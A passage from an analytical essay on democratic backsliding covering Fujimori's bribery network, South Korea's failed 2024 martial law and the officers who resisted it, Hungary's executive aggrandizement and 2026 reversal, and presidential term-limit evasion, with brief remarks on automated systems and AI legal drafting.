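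The prices fit this account but don't prove it. They measure what Montesinos was willing to pay, which depended on his judgement of the danger and on how hard each seller could bargain. Judges were cheap partly because Fujimori had purged the courts in 1992 and then made most judges easy to dismiss. They might have cost far more if their posts had been secure. The study also can't rank the army by price, because Montesinos rewarded its officers mostly with promotions.

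The treatment of Baruch Ivcher, Channel 2's majority owner, supports the more modest conclusion that the checks on the government protected one another. In 1997 his channel reported on torture by the SIN and on Montesinos's income. The government revoked his Peruvian citizenship, and foreigners could not legally own a television channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had refused a $19 million bribe six months earlier. Montesinos could punish an owner who refused to be bought only because he already controlled the judge. The punishment also led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

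### How the tapes helped to bring down the government

Fujimori won his third term in May 2000, in an election that many regarded as rigged. That September Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's bookkeeper and mistress, took a tape from Montesinos's office. It showed Montesinos paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Two other opposition congressmen obtained the tape, and one played it at a press conference on 14 September.

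Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. But he had never bribed Channel N, a small cable station whose owners also published the newspaper *El Comercio*. Channel N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford cable. The other channels soon broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people already knew about it. Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who reminded him of the other tapes. Fujimori then fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

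The records that had tied people to Montesinos became evidence against them. About 1,600 Peruvians faced criminal charges, and the receipts and contracts supplied details missing from the films. Newspapers had reported corruption for years, but Montesinos could deny their reports and attack the journalists, whereas films of him handing over the money were much harder to deny.

Exposure doesn't always have this effect. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido note that Fujimori was already weaker when the tape appeared, because growth had averaged only 1.2 percent a year since 1998 and the election had set off street protests. Cameron's *Retrospective reflections* gives more weight to splits inside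 the government, which opened once the network of bribery and blackmail became public.

### Whose cooperation Fujimori needed

- Before April 1992, he needed Montesinos as a link to the armed forces and commanders who would support him against Congress. It also helped that Congress let General Hermoza's speech pass unpunished.
- On the night of 5 April, the head of the Joint Command had to sign the arrest order, and soldiers and police had to occupy the buildings and keep legislators and judges out.
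- To control the courts, he needed lawyers who would take the dismissed judges' seats and an attorney general who would treat parts of the constitution as suspended.
- During the next few weeks, he depended on public approval and on foreign governments that would settle for a new congress instead of insisting on the old one.
- For the new constitution, he needed some opposition parties to take part in the election, his own members to vote for the text, and a majority in the referendum.
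- From 1993 to 2000, he needed loyal officers in the top posts, enough compliant judges, ministries that would pass cash to the SIN and the owners of all the widely watched channels. After the 2000 election he also needed at least ten legislators from other parties.
- Montesinos needed his own staff to keep the tapes secret, and in September 2000 his bookkeeper stopped doing so.

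## South Korea's failed martial law, 2024

Like Fujimori, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea faced a legislature controlled by his opponents and had put loyal officers in top military posts. Late on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got into the building to vote against martial law about two and a half hours later, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

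### The dispute with the Assembly

Yoon, a former prosecutor general, won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point. His People Power Party (PPP) never had a majority in the Assembly, and after the April 2024 election it held 108 of 300 seats. GIGA describes both sides as playing constitutional hardball, which means using arguably lawful powers in ways that break settled expectations. The opposition proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials and tried to cut the 2025 budget. Yoon blocked its bills and used prosecutors against opponents and critical media.

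He also gave key security posts to men from his old high school. They included the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defence Counterintelligence Command, a military intelligence unit. GIGA reports that planning for martial law began as early as March 2024 and that Kim met the commanders secretly during the year, sometimes with Yoon present.

### The night by the clock

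Yoon declared emergency martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m., promising to eradicate pro-North Korean forces. Yoon's cabinet had discussed the plan for only five minutes, according to Yoomin Won's *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (2024). About 1,900 police then blocked the entrances to the Assembly.

At 11:25 p.m. the army chief, General Park An-su, became martial law commander and soon issued Decree No. 1. It banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. South Korea's constitution allows martial law to restrict the press and public meetings but gives the president no power over the legislature. It also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it, so to keep it in place, Yoon had to stop 151 legislators from meeting.

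The first helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40 p.m., and more than 200 soldiers had landed by around midnight. Some legislators climbed over the walls to get in, while staff barricaded the doors. At about 12:45 a.m. soldiers broke second-floor windows and entered, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Television channels and people with phones broadcast the events live. At about 1:01 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law.

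The soldiers began to leave soon after the vote, but Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until 4:27 a.m., almost three and a half hours after it. The cabinet approved the decision three minutes later.

### The orders to remove and arrest politicians

According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the Constitutional Court's later verdict, Yoon told the head of the army's Special Warfare Command and others that the Assembly seemed to lack a quorum, and ordered them to break down the doors and drag out everyone inside. The defence minister told Yeo to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker, the party leaders and a recently retired chief justice, so that soldiers could arrest them if necessary. Won's list of 15 names also includes Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, with whom Yoon had fallen out.

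The evidence for the order to drag out legislators comes mostly from Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the Special Warfare Command. Three days after the declaration, Kwak said the defence minister had given him the order and he had defied it because it was clearly illegal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). On 10 December he told the Assembly that the order had come from Yoon himself. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Yoon's lawyer, Seok Dong-hyun, denied the president had ever said "arrest them" or "drag them out".

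Asia Business Daily's *Sixth Impeachment Trial at the Constitutional Court* (2025) reports that the head of the 707th Special Missions Group, the elite unit that broke into the building, also testified that there was no order to pull legislators out. His testimony doesn't settle what Yoon told Kwak, because Kwak says he did not carry out the order. The Constitutional Court accepted Kwak's testimony after hearing the challenges to his credibility.

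Other officers did receive such orders, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025). Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was told to bring the legislators out, but he instructed his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki was ordered to remove legislators and disperse the crowd, and did little to carry out either order. Yoon called Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, and asked him to help with the arrests, but Hong did not help. Arrest squads went to party leaders' offices and other places but detained nobody.

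Meanwhile, about 300 soldiers met much less resistance when they took over offices of the National Election Commission. Yoon accused the commission of having such poor computer security that nobody could trust election results. The Constitutional Court found that the soldiers restricted access to the headquarters, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems, all without a warrant. When Yeo ordered troops to search and seize the commission's servers, all seven members of his legal office objected.

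### Why it failed

Soldiers entered the Assembly building only about 15 minutes before the vote, partly because Colonel Kim Moon-sang had delayed their helicopters. The helicopters needed his approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. Won estimates that this delayed the troops by 40 minutes, one of the longest delays they faced. Without it, they would have had almost an hour inside before the vote, and probably fewer legislators to remove. Kim's question was routine, but an automated system in his place would have required an answer only if someone had designed it to.

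Most of the resisters Won names were colonels or lieutenant colonels, well below the commanders whom Yoon and his defence minister had brought into the plan. GIGA, which is more critical of the army, says that some soldiers stalled or refused but that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed unlawful orders. Officers who expected prosecution also had reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Even so, the helicopter delay is easier to verify than anyone's motives, and the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote partly to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

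The legislators' speed mattered because their vote had immediate legal force. Peru's Congress rejected its dissolution and swore in a rival president, but it had no comparable way to end Fujimori's emergency measures. In Seoul, the soldiers started to withdraw before Yoon conceded, which suggests that the vote itself changed what they were willing to do.

Crowds also slowed the troops. Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and urged people to come and defend it. GIGA credits the civilians who confronted the soldiers with keeping them out of the main hall. The 707th's commander said he had planned to use the main entrance but decided to break a window because so many people were at the front gate. The soldiers were armed but tried to avoid violence and fired no shots, which is partly why the crowd could obstruct them.

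Some members of Yoon's own party, the PPP, voted to lift martial law, but the other parties held 192 seats, more than the 151 votes needed. The PPP's defectors mattered more later in the month, when the Assembly tried to impeach him. Impeachment needs 200 votes, and the first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most PPP members walked out. A week later, a second attempt passed with 204 votes, so at least 12 must have come from the PPP.

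GIGA also thinks a "less amateurish attempt" might have succeeded. Fujimori's soldiers were already enforcing his decree when he announced it on television. Yoon announced martial law before his troops were enforcing it, and their helicopters did not yet have permission to fly over the capital. This is strong evidence of bad planning, especially after months of secret meetings. It could also support Yoon's claim that he only meant to give a warning, but a warning would not have required dragging legislators out of the chamber.

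Poor planning gave legislators time, the air controller and the crowd gave them more, and the law allowed them to use it. The evidence is too thin to tell whether the attempt would still have failed without any one of these factors. But it is fairly clear that defections from the PPP did not decide the first vote.

### Yoon's removal and trials

The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, which suspended him from office. When investigators came to arrest him, the Presidential Security Service kept them out, and the investigators did not detain him until 15 January 2025. Four days later, his supporters stormed a courthouse and searched for the judge who had issued a warrant to keep him in custody.

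On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court's eight sitting justices unanimously removed Yoon from office. He argued that the opposition had paralysed the government and that he had declared martial law to alert the public. The court accepted that the opposition had brought an unusual number of impeachments and should have sought compromise. But only two of the impeachment trials were in progress when he declared martial law, the disputed laws had not taken effect, and the 2024 budget was still in force. He could have used his veto or waited for the courts. Eungi Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025), explains that the justices rejected the idea of martial law as a "warning" because the law requires an actual crisis that police cannot manage.

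Lee Jae-myung, who had been on the arrest list, won the presidential election that June. The criminal trials have continued since then:

- **Insurrection.** On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment. It found that he had used troops and police illegally to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and establish unchecked rule for a "considerable time", according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Both sides appealed, and prosecutors again asked for a death sentence, although South Korea has executed nobody since 1997. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027.
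- **The cabinet meeting and resisting arrest.** On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, which is final. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) lists the offences: denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying and then destroying the official proclamation, and using his security forces to resist arrest.
- **Perjury.** In September 2026 the High Court upheld his acquittal over testimony that he had intended to hold a cabinet meeting. The judges thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum legal requirements, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).
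- **Drone flights.** On 4 December 2026 the High Court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23. It found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law, but it interpreted the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly than the lower court had, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reported. His lawyers say the flights answered North Korean balloons carrying rubbish.

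Yoon still says he is innocent. In his final statement at his insurrection appeal on 5 November 2026, he said he had acted within his constitutional rights and had not sought long-term power, according to the reporter Yoon Min-sik's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (2026).

Courts have also punished people who obeyed Yoon only in part. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sealed off the Assembly after six calls from Yoon but, in Won's account, refused to arrest legislators or track down people on the list. He was sentenced to 12 years in prison and told the appeal court that he regretted not actively opposing the orders. Kwak had sent troops but refused to drag legislators out. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to nine years and four other commanders, including Yeo and Park, to between 10 and 18, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders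 get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

### Who carried out the orders

The table combines the Constitutional Court's findings with Won's account of individual officers and Kwak's testimony.

| Order | Who had to carry it out | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Seal off the Assembly | Cho Ji-ho, national police chief, and about 1,900 police | Obeyed, though some legislators climbed the walls |
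| Let military helicopters cross Seoul | Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Refused three times, delaying them by about 40 minutes |
| Enter the Assembly and drag legislators out | Kwak Jong-keun, special warfare commander | Sent troops, who broke in, but says he defied the order to drag anyone out |
| Bring legislators out of the Assembly | Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Kept his troops from crossing the bridge |
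| Remove legislators and disperse the crowd | Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki | Stalled |
| Locate 14 people for possible arrest | Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence commander | Obeyed, and asked the intelligence service for help |
| Help the counterintelligence command with the arrests | Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Did not help |
| Arrest legislators and locate people on a list | Cho Ji-ho | Did not cooperate |
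| Occupy the election commission and inspect its computers | About 300 soldiers | Obeyed: took staff phones and filmed the computers |
| Search and seize the election commission's servers | Yeo's troops, with advice from his legal office | All seven legal officers objected |
| Set up a joint military and police situation room | Army 1st Corps | Sent no troops after its legal director called the order illegal; other corps did send troops |

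## Executive aggrandizement: gaining power by legal steps

Executive aggrandizement rarely gives opponents one clear measure to vote against, as South Korean legislators had on the night of Yoon's martial law. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo treats the use of democratic channels as its defining feature: voters or legislators approve each change, or a freely elected official decrees it, so the leader can say that the public chose it.

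Fujimori and Ecuador's president Rafael Correa both got rid of a hostile congress. Fujimori did it in one night, illegally and with tanks. Correa moved more slowly, gave each step a legal form and acted without a public show of military force. He held a referendum in 2007, in which 82 percent of voters backed a new constitutional assembly. He then persuaded the assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and make the laws itself. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved the assembly's constitution.

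Speed is the least reliable of these differences, because executive aggrandizement can also happen quickly. In Turkey, more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months of a 2014 law that gave the justice minister more control over the judiciary. Nord and colleagues describe the changes in the United States in 2025 as the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history.

Bermeo counts five self-coups by elected leaders in the 1990s but finds only one democracy, Niger, with a self-coup between 2000 and 2013. Chin and Wright place a third of all post-war self-coup attempts in the latest decade. Both findings can be true because Bermeo counts only leaders who suspend the constitution outright, and her figures stop before the rise that Chin and Wright describe.

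### Why each step is easy to defend

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele uses the term "autocratic legalism" for elected leaders' use of legal and constitutional changes to remove the limits on their power. She writes in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) that democracies differ widely in how they choose judges, draw districts and regulate broadcasters, and that most of these arrangements are legitimate. But some combinations of them are dangerous, and a leader can defend each part by pointing to a respectable country that has it.

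A long term of office protects a chief prosecutor from political pressure, and requiring a two-thirds vote to appoint one normally forces parties to agree on a candidate. But a party with two-thirds of the seats can choose the prosecutor alone, and the long term then keeps its choice in office after the party loses an election.

Varol (2015) calls a similar pattern "stealth authoritarianism". He argues that newer authoritarians keep power through the same legal mechanisms that democracies use, such as libel suits and election laws, and that this makes their abuses harder to detect and reverse. Scheppele focuses on leaders who rebuild the constitution, while Varol's account also covers ordinary laws that governments use for political purposes.

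Some of the institutions that leaders attack also deserve criticism. Bermeo points out that a court or newspaper may have protected corrupt politicians, so people who defend it lose credibility. Leaders may also have reason to fear their opponents. All three of Correa's elected predecessors, for example, lost office early. Changes to electoral commissions or district boundaries seem too technical to draw mass protests, and a government can dismiss the lawyers and journalists who object as defenders of the old elite. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, who studied 16 cases, similarly conclude in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions".

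### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's 2010 parliamentary election. Hungary has a single-chamber parliament, and a two-thirds vote was enough to amend the constitution, so Fidesz could change any law by itself. In 2011 it adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with no votes from other parties.

According to Scheppele, Fidesz took about three years to capture Hungary's Constitutional Court. It raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and filled the new seats. At the same time, it let individuals complain to the court about violations of their rights, which would bring many more cases and so make the need for more judges plausible. Critics disagreed about whether this was court-packing or support for an overworked court. Erdoğan had made much the same change in Turkey a year earlier.

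Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges on the ordinary courts. Hungarian judges rise by seniority, so the oldest judges ran the courts, and forcing them out opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The government said it was bringing judges into line with the general pension age and making room for younger lawyers. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the abrupt change was age discrimination, but it didn't decide whether the government had tried to take over the courts.

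A new election law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts and ended run-off votes, which had let losing parties unite behind one candidate in the second round. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 percent of the vote. Fidesz also benefited from state resources, including data that citizens had given the government for other purposes. Changes to parliamentary procedure had made it harder for opposition members to speak or propose amendments.

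Fidesz brought public broadcasting under its influence early. In 2018 friendly owners gave more than 400 private outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. Scheppele wrote that by then Hungary's media had been "monopolized". The government later set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, which its opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics and independent journalists.

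Fidesz also prepared for the possibility of losing an election. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) describes how it gave the heads of courts and oversight bodies long terms and expanded the use of "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. These laws came to cover around 35 areas, including parts of tax and family policy. A Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. Fidesz appointees could therefore have brought down a later government without Fidesz winning an election.

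### The government's own account

Orbán described the 2010 election result as a revolution at the ballot box. Fidesz said the Fundamental Law completed Hungary's break with communism, and the law's preamble declares the 1949 constitution invalid. Legislators had rewritten almost all of that constitution in 1989 and 1990, though it still formally dated from 1949. When European institutions objected to particular laws, the government replied that other EU members had similar ones.

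The reply about other countries is often accurate, but it leaves out how the laws work together. The argument from election results is stronger, because Fidesz won a clear majority of votes in 2010 under rules it had not written, and it won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. But the later victories came under rules and in a media market that Fidesz had shaped, so they are weaker evidence of what voters would have chosen in a fair contest.

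### The 2026 election

Fidesz lost the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 to TISZA, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar that had never contested one before, and Orbán conceded. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported 53.6 percent of the vote for TISZA and 37.8 percent for Fidesz with nearly all ballots counted. Turnout was a record 79.5 percent, according to preliminary results in PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026).

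Early reports gave TISZA 138 seats, but the final number was 141 of 199, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). TISZA won 71 percent of the seats with just over half of the vote because the electoral system strongly favoured whichever party came first. Fidesz had expected to come first.

Scheppele warned in a 2018 essay that voters who had cheered such leaders would find them "impossible to remove" once the constitutional system was gone. She also allowed that some of these regimes might become democratic again, and thought Poland had a better chance than Hungary. Bermeo was more hopeful, writing in 2016 that power "can be clawed back" while some electoral competition survives. The Hungarian result supports Bermeo on whether voters can remove such a government, but it is less clear how easily they can do so. *Democracy in Trouble*, which compares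 countries where democracy survived with similar ones where it broke down, finds that the surviving democracies had leaders who made critical errors, including major policy blunders.

Orbán's defeat did not by itself dismantle the system he had built, either. TISZA needed 133 seats to change the constitution and cardinal laws, and it won only eight more. With 130 seats it could have governed comfortably, but Fidesz's appointees would have stayed in office and TISZA could not have changed the law in dozens of policy areas. One election was enough to undo the legal structure only because TISZA's majority was as large as the one Fidesz had used to build it.

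### How V-Dem measures the decline

The *Democracy Report* from the research project V-Dem classed Hungary as an "electoral autocracy" at the end of 2025. This means that Hungary held multiparty elections, but they were not free and fair enough, or people had too little freedom of expression and association, for the country to count as a democracy. Less than four months later, the governing party lost an election.

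V-Dem's experts answer questions about a country, such as how far its government censors the media, mostly on scales from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. V-Dem classifies a country as moving towards autocracy when its score on the electoral democracy index falls by more than 0.01 a year and by more than 0.1 in total over several years. A country that loses 0.02 a year for six years therefore qualifies, but one that loses 0.04 a year for two years and then stops does not. Because a slow decline may take years to reach the threshold, V-Dem often adds countries to its counts for earlier years.

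The 44 countries on the list for 2025 contain a record 41 percent of the world's population, though the number of countries has fallen from 50 in 2021. Some, including Russia and Turkey, left the list because they had already become autocracies, according to Nord and colleagues. Governments in 32 of the 44 had increased media censorship, the most common tactic.

The size of the global decline in democracy depends heavily on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by 10 percent since its peak in 2012, back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, back to its 1978 level, largely because of changes in a few very populous countries.

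Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy had declined globally in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at indicators that need little expert judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and by how much, and found little evidence that the world had become less democratic over the previous decade. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they keep reading about democratic decline, and now give lower scores for the same conduct. Or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that only experts notice. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation but thought the evidence did not establish it.

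Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that election results and similar facts cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing which facts to count also takes judgement. They found little sign that their experts had become harsher over time.

Simple indicators miss executive aggrandizement. A count of Hungary's elections between 2010 and 2022 shows that one party won four times, but not who owned the television stations or chose the judges. But experts who know that a leader has a bad reputation may interpret each new law in the worst way, and they should have to explain a government's defeat. The Hungarian government's defeat shows that "electoral autocracy" covers some countries where voters can still change the government. It doesn't show that V-Dem was wrong, since a party can lose an unfair election. The disagreement over measurement matters less for the average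 country, whose measured decline is modest, than for claims about the average person. Little and Meng's paper appeared before the American scores fell in 2025, so it cannot show whether that fall is real.

### Telling a mandate from entrenchment

Every elected government uses its majority to change laws that its opponents like. Scheppele proposes a test for when it has gone too far, which she calls self-sustaining democracy. Under it, voters must remain able to choose their leaders, hold them to account and replace them. A government may not abolish elections or damage what fair elections depend on, including independent courts, a varied media, neutral election officials and effective opposition parties. By this test, a government with a mandate may raise taxes or nationalise a railway but may not fill the election commission with loyalists.

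Magyar's own reforms are a hard test for the criterion. On 13 July 2026 parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz legislators had elected, and restored an age limit of 70 that removed four of the 15 Constitutional Court judges. Magyar said that voters had given him a mandate to do this and that Fidesz's system prevented real change even after the party's defeat. Correa had made a very similar argument in Ecuador, saying that his side "had won the elections, but not power". A leader can make this argument about fair checks as well as unfair ones, so one has to look at each provision separately.

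Several of these changes pass the test easily. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws and elect its own president. Judges have a larger part in choosing who runs the courts. Fewer subjects require a two-thirds vote, so a future government with a bare majority, even a Fidesz one, could reverse more of TISZA's policies.

The amendment also bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament, including past service, from standing again. This excludes 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election and probably very few from TISZA, which is new to parliament. A retroactive term limit in a separate June amendment had already stopped Orbán from returning as prime minister. Voters could still choose Fidesz, but these provisions weaken the main opposition party, so they fail Scheppele's test. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026)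 call the parliamentary limit the amendment's "most problematic" provision and object that it falls mostly on the opposition. All three are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that supports dismantling Orbán's system.

The president's removal is harder to judge. His post was mostly ceremonial, but he could send new laws to the Constitutional Court. Removing him weakened a check on the government if he was a neutral guardian, but if he was a party loyalist, keeping him would have let the losing party obstruct the new government. His office, the Sándor Palace, argued in *Questions addressed to the Venice Commission* (2026) that the rules for electing and removing presidents had been essentially the same since 1990 and that no European body had found fault with them. That argument defends how he got the post, but Magyar's complaint was that he had failed to resist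 Orbán's abuses while in office.

Settling this by Scheppele's criterion requires judging the officeholder, which is where a government is least likely to be impartial. It is easier to check who chooses the successors. Parliament, where TISZA has two-thirds of the seats, elects an interim president for up to five years. Fazekas and colleagues proposed removing more judges than the amendment did, by ending the terms of all those whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition. But they also proposed giving today's opposition a meaningful part in selecting the replacements, with safeguards against stalling. Without that, TISZA can fill the vacancies much as Fidesz did.

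They also criticise the procedure. The government allowed five days for public comment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for draft laws, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) points out. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) defends the amendment as an exceptional and temporary step towards a renewed constitutional order. Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court to intervene, but seven of its judges withdrew, leaving it without the ten it needed to decide, Daily News Hungary reported. He then signed the amendment, saying he had no choice, and stepped down, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

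Magyar has promised that a permanent constitution will follow wide consultation and will not exclude the other side. In August, Fazekas and colleagues expected drafting to begin in September and end with a referendum. Magyar announced the start of the work on 2 December, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026). TISZA has enough seats to adopt the text without opposition votes, as Fidesz did in 2011.

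## Getting around term limits, with AI doing legal work

Hungary's new government used a retroactive term limit to keep Viktor Orbán from returning as prime minister. More often, a leader tries to stay in office past a limit already in the constitution. Any method of attempting this is called term-limit evasion.

Some leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries ignored term limits. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) found no president who had done so since 2000. They think this is because the rule is so clear that anyone can tell when a second term ends. China's government routinely violates its constitution's free speech clause without amending it, but it amended the constitution to let Xi Jinping serve more than ten years. In a later article quoted in Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*,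 the same scholars describe leaders' methods as increasingly "sophisticated and legalistic".

Evading term limits this way is constitutional hardball, meaning it is arguably lawful but contrary to settled expectations. Tushnet (2004) writes in *Constitutional Hardball* that the legal arguments for such moves are sometimes barely defensible and that control of the whole national government is at stake. AI that does legal work might help a leader by writing those arguments.

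### How presidents try to stay

Versteeg and colleagues examined 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term was due to end between 2000 and August 2018. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of which succeeded. Six of the 60 were meant to help a past or future president instead of the one in office. They did not count jokes and passing remarks, including those Donald Trump made in his first term.

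The study reports that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Sixty attempts among 234 presidents is closer to a quarter, so the one-third figure presumably excludes presidents who lost office early.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Failed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 15 | Rwanda, where Paul Kagame may now stay until 2034 |
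| Adopt a new constitution and count terms from zero | 5 | 0 | Sudan under Omar al-Bashir |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 1 | Nicaragua under Daniel Ortega |
| Install a successor the leader can control | 6 | 4 | Russia, where Dmitry Medvedev stood in for Vladimir Putin |
| Delay the election | 3 | 0 | Angola |

Attempts listed as successes in the table did not always keep the president in office. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the Constitutional Court that his first term did not count toward the limit, then lost the 2012 election partly because voters resented the manoeuvre.

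All 16 amendments to abolish the term limit altogether succeeded, while 11 of the 15 that would have added a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because presidents who dominate the legislature try to abolish the limit, while those less sure of winning ask for one more term.

### What stopped the failed attempts

Public resistance stopped 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. Thousands of people protested, some of them burned part of the Congress building, and the Catholic Church opposed the plan. Cartes gave up and announced it first in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament building and the army forced out Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. An amendment gives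 groups that agree on little else one proposal to oppose, which helps them organise.

In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party refused to let him get around term limits. Other politicians in a ruling party want their turn as president, and some of them will leave the party if it never comes.

Only one court stopped an attempt to amend a term limit. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on letting Álvaro Uribe run for a third term, and he left office even though some polls put his approval at 90 percent. Niger's court tried to block a similar referendum in 2009, but President Mamadou Tandja replaced the judges and held it anyway. The army overthrew him in February 2010. Courts more often help the president, and they played some part in 30 percent of the successful evasions.

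### Peru, Bolivia and El Salvador

Peru's 1993 constitution allowed a president one immediate re-election, and Alberto Fujimori had already won in 1990 and 1995. In August 1996 his majority in Congress passed a law of "authentic interpretation", under which his first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution. In January 1997, three of the seven judges on the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the law could not apply to Fujimori, while the others abstained. Congress dismissed the three judges in May. Opponents then collected more than a million signatures for a referendum on the law, but Congress blocked the referendum in 1998.

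Fujimori had an arguable legal case. Bolivia's Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument in 2013, when it ruled that Evo Morales's first term did not count because it came before the 2009 constitution. According to Versteeg and colleagues, the legality of that decision was never seriously in doubt, although Morales had reportedly promised not to run again. In Peru, Fujimori won because his party had the votes to remove the judges who disagreed with him.

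Morales needed a much bolder argument for his next term. In February 2016 Bolivian voters narrowly rejected a proposal to let him run again, so his allies went to the Constitutional Court. In November 2017 it removed the limit in an 80-page ruling that relied on two main arguments:

- Human rights treaties protect the right to take part in politics, and Bolivia's constitution ranks such treaties above itself.
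- The drafters had not really wanted term limits, although they put them in four separate articles. They had accepted them only as a compromise to get the constitution approved.

The second argument would undo almost any constitutional bargain, since each side accepts terms it did not want. The first at least rested on a real clause. But in 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the main treaty in question, advised that the treaty contains no right to indefinite re-election. Morales had already run in 2019 and resigned amid a dispute over the result. The Bolivian court had been unlikely to refuse him because, although voters elect its judges, each candidate first needs the approval of two-thirds of the legislature, which his party dominated.

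In May 2021, legislators from the party of El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, dismissed and replaced all five members of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. That September, the new judges ruled that he could seek a second consecutive term if he left office six months before it began, although several articles of the constitution appeared to forbid consecutive terms. He took leave in December 2023 and won the election in February 2024.

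The legislature then made the change permanent. In January 2025 it dropped the rule that a newly elected legislature must confirm any constitutional amendment. On 31 July it voted 57 to three to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and bring the next election forward to 2027. Ortega had taken the same two steps in Nicaragua, where a 2009 court ruling let him run again and a 2014 amendment abolished the limit.

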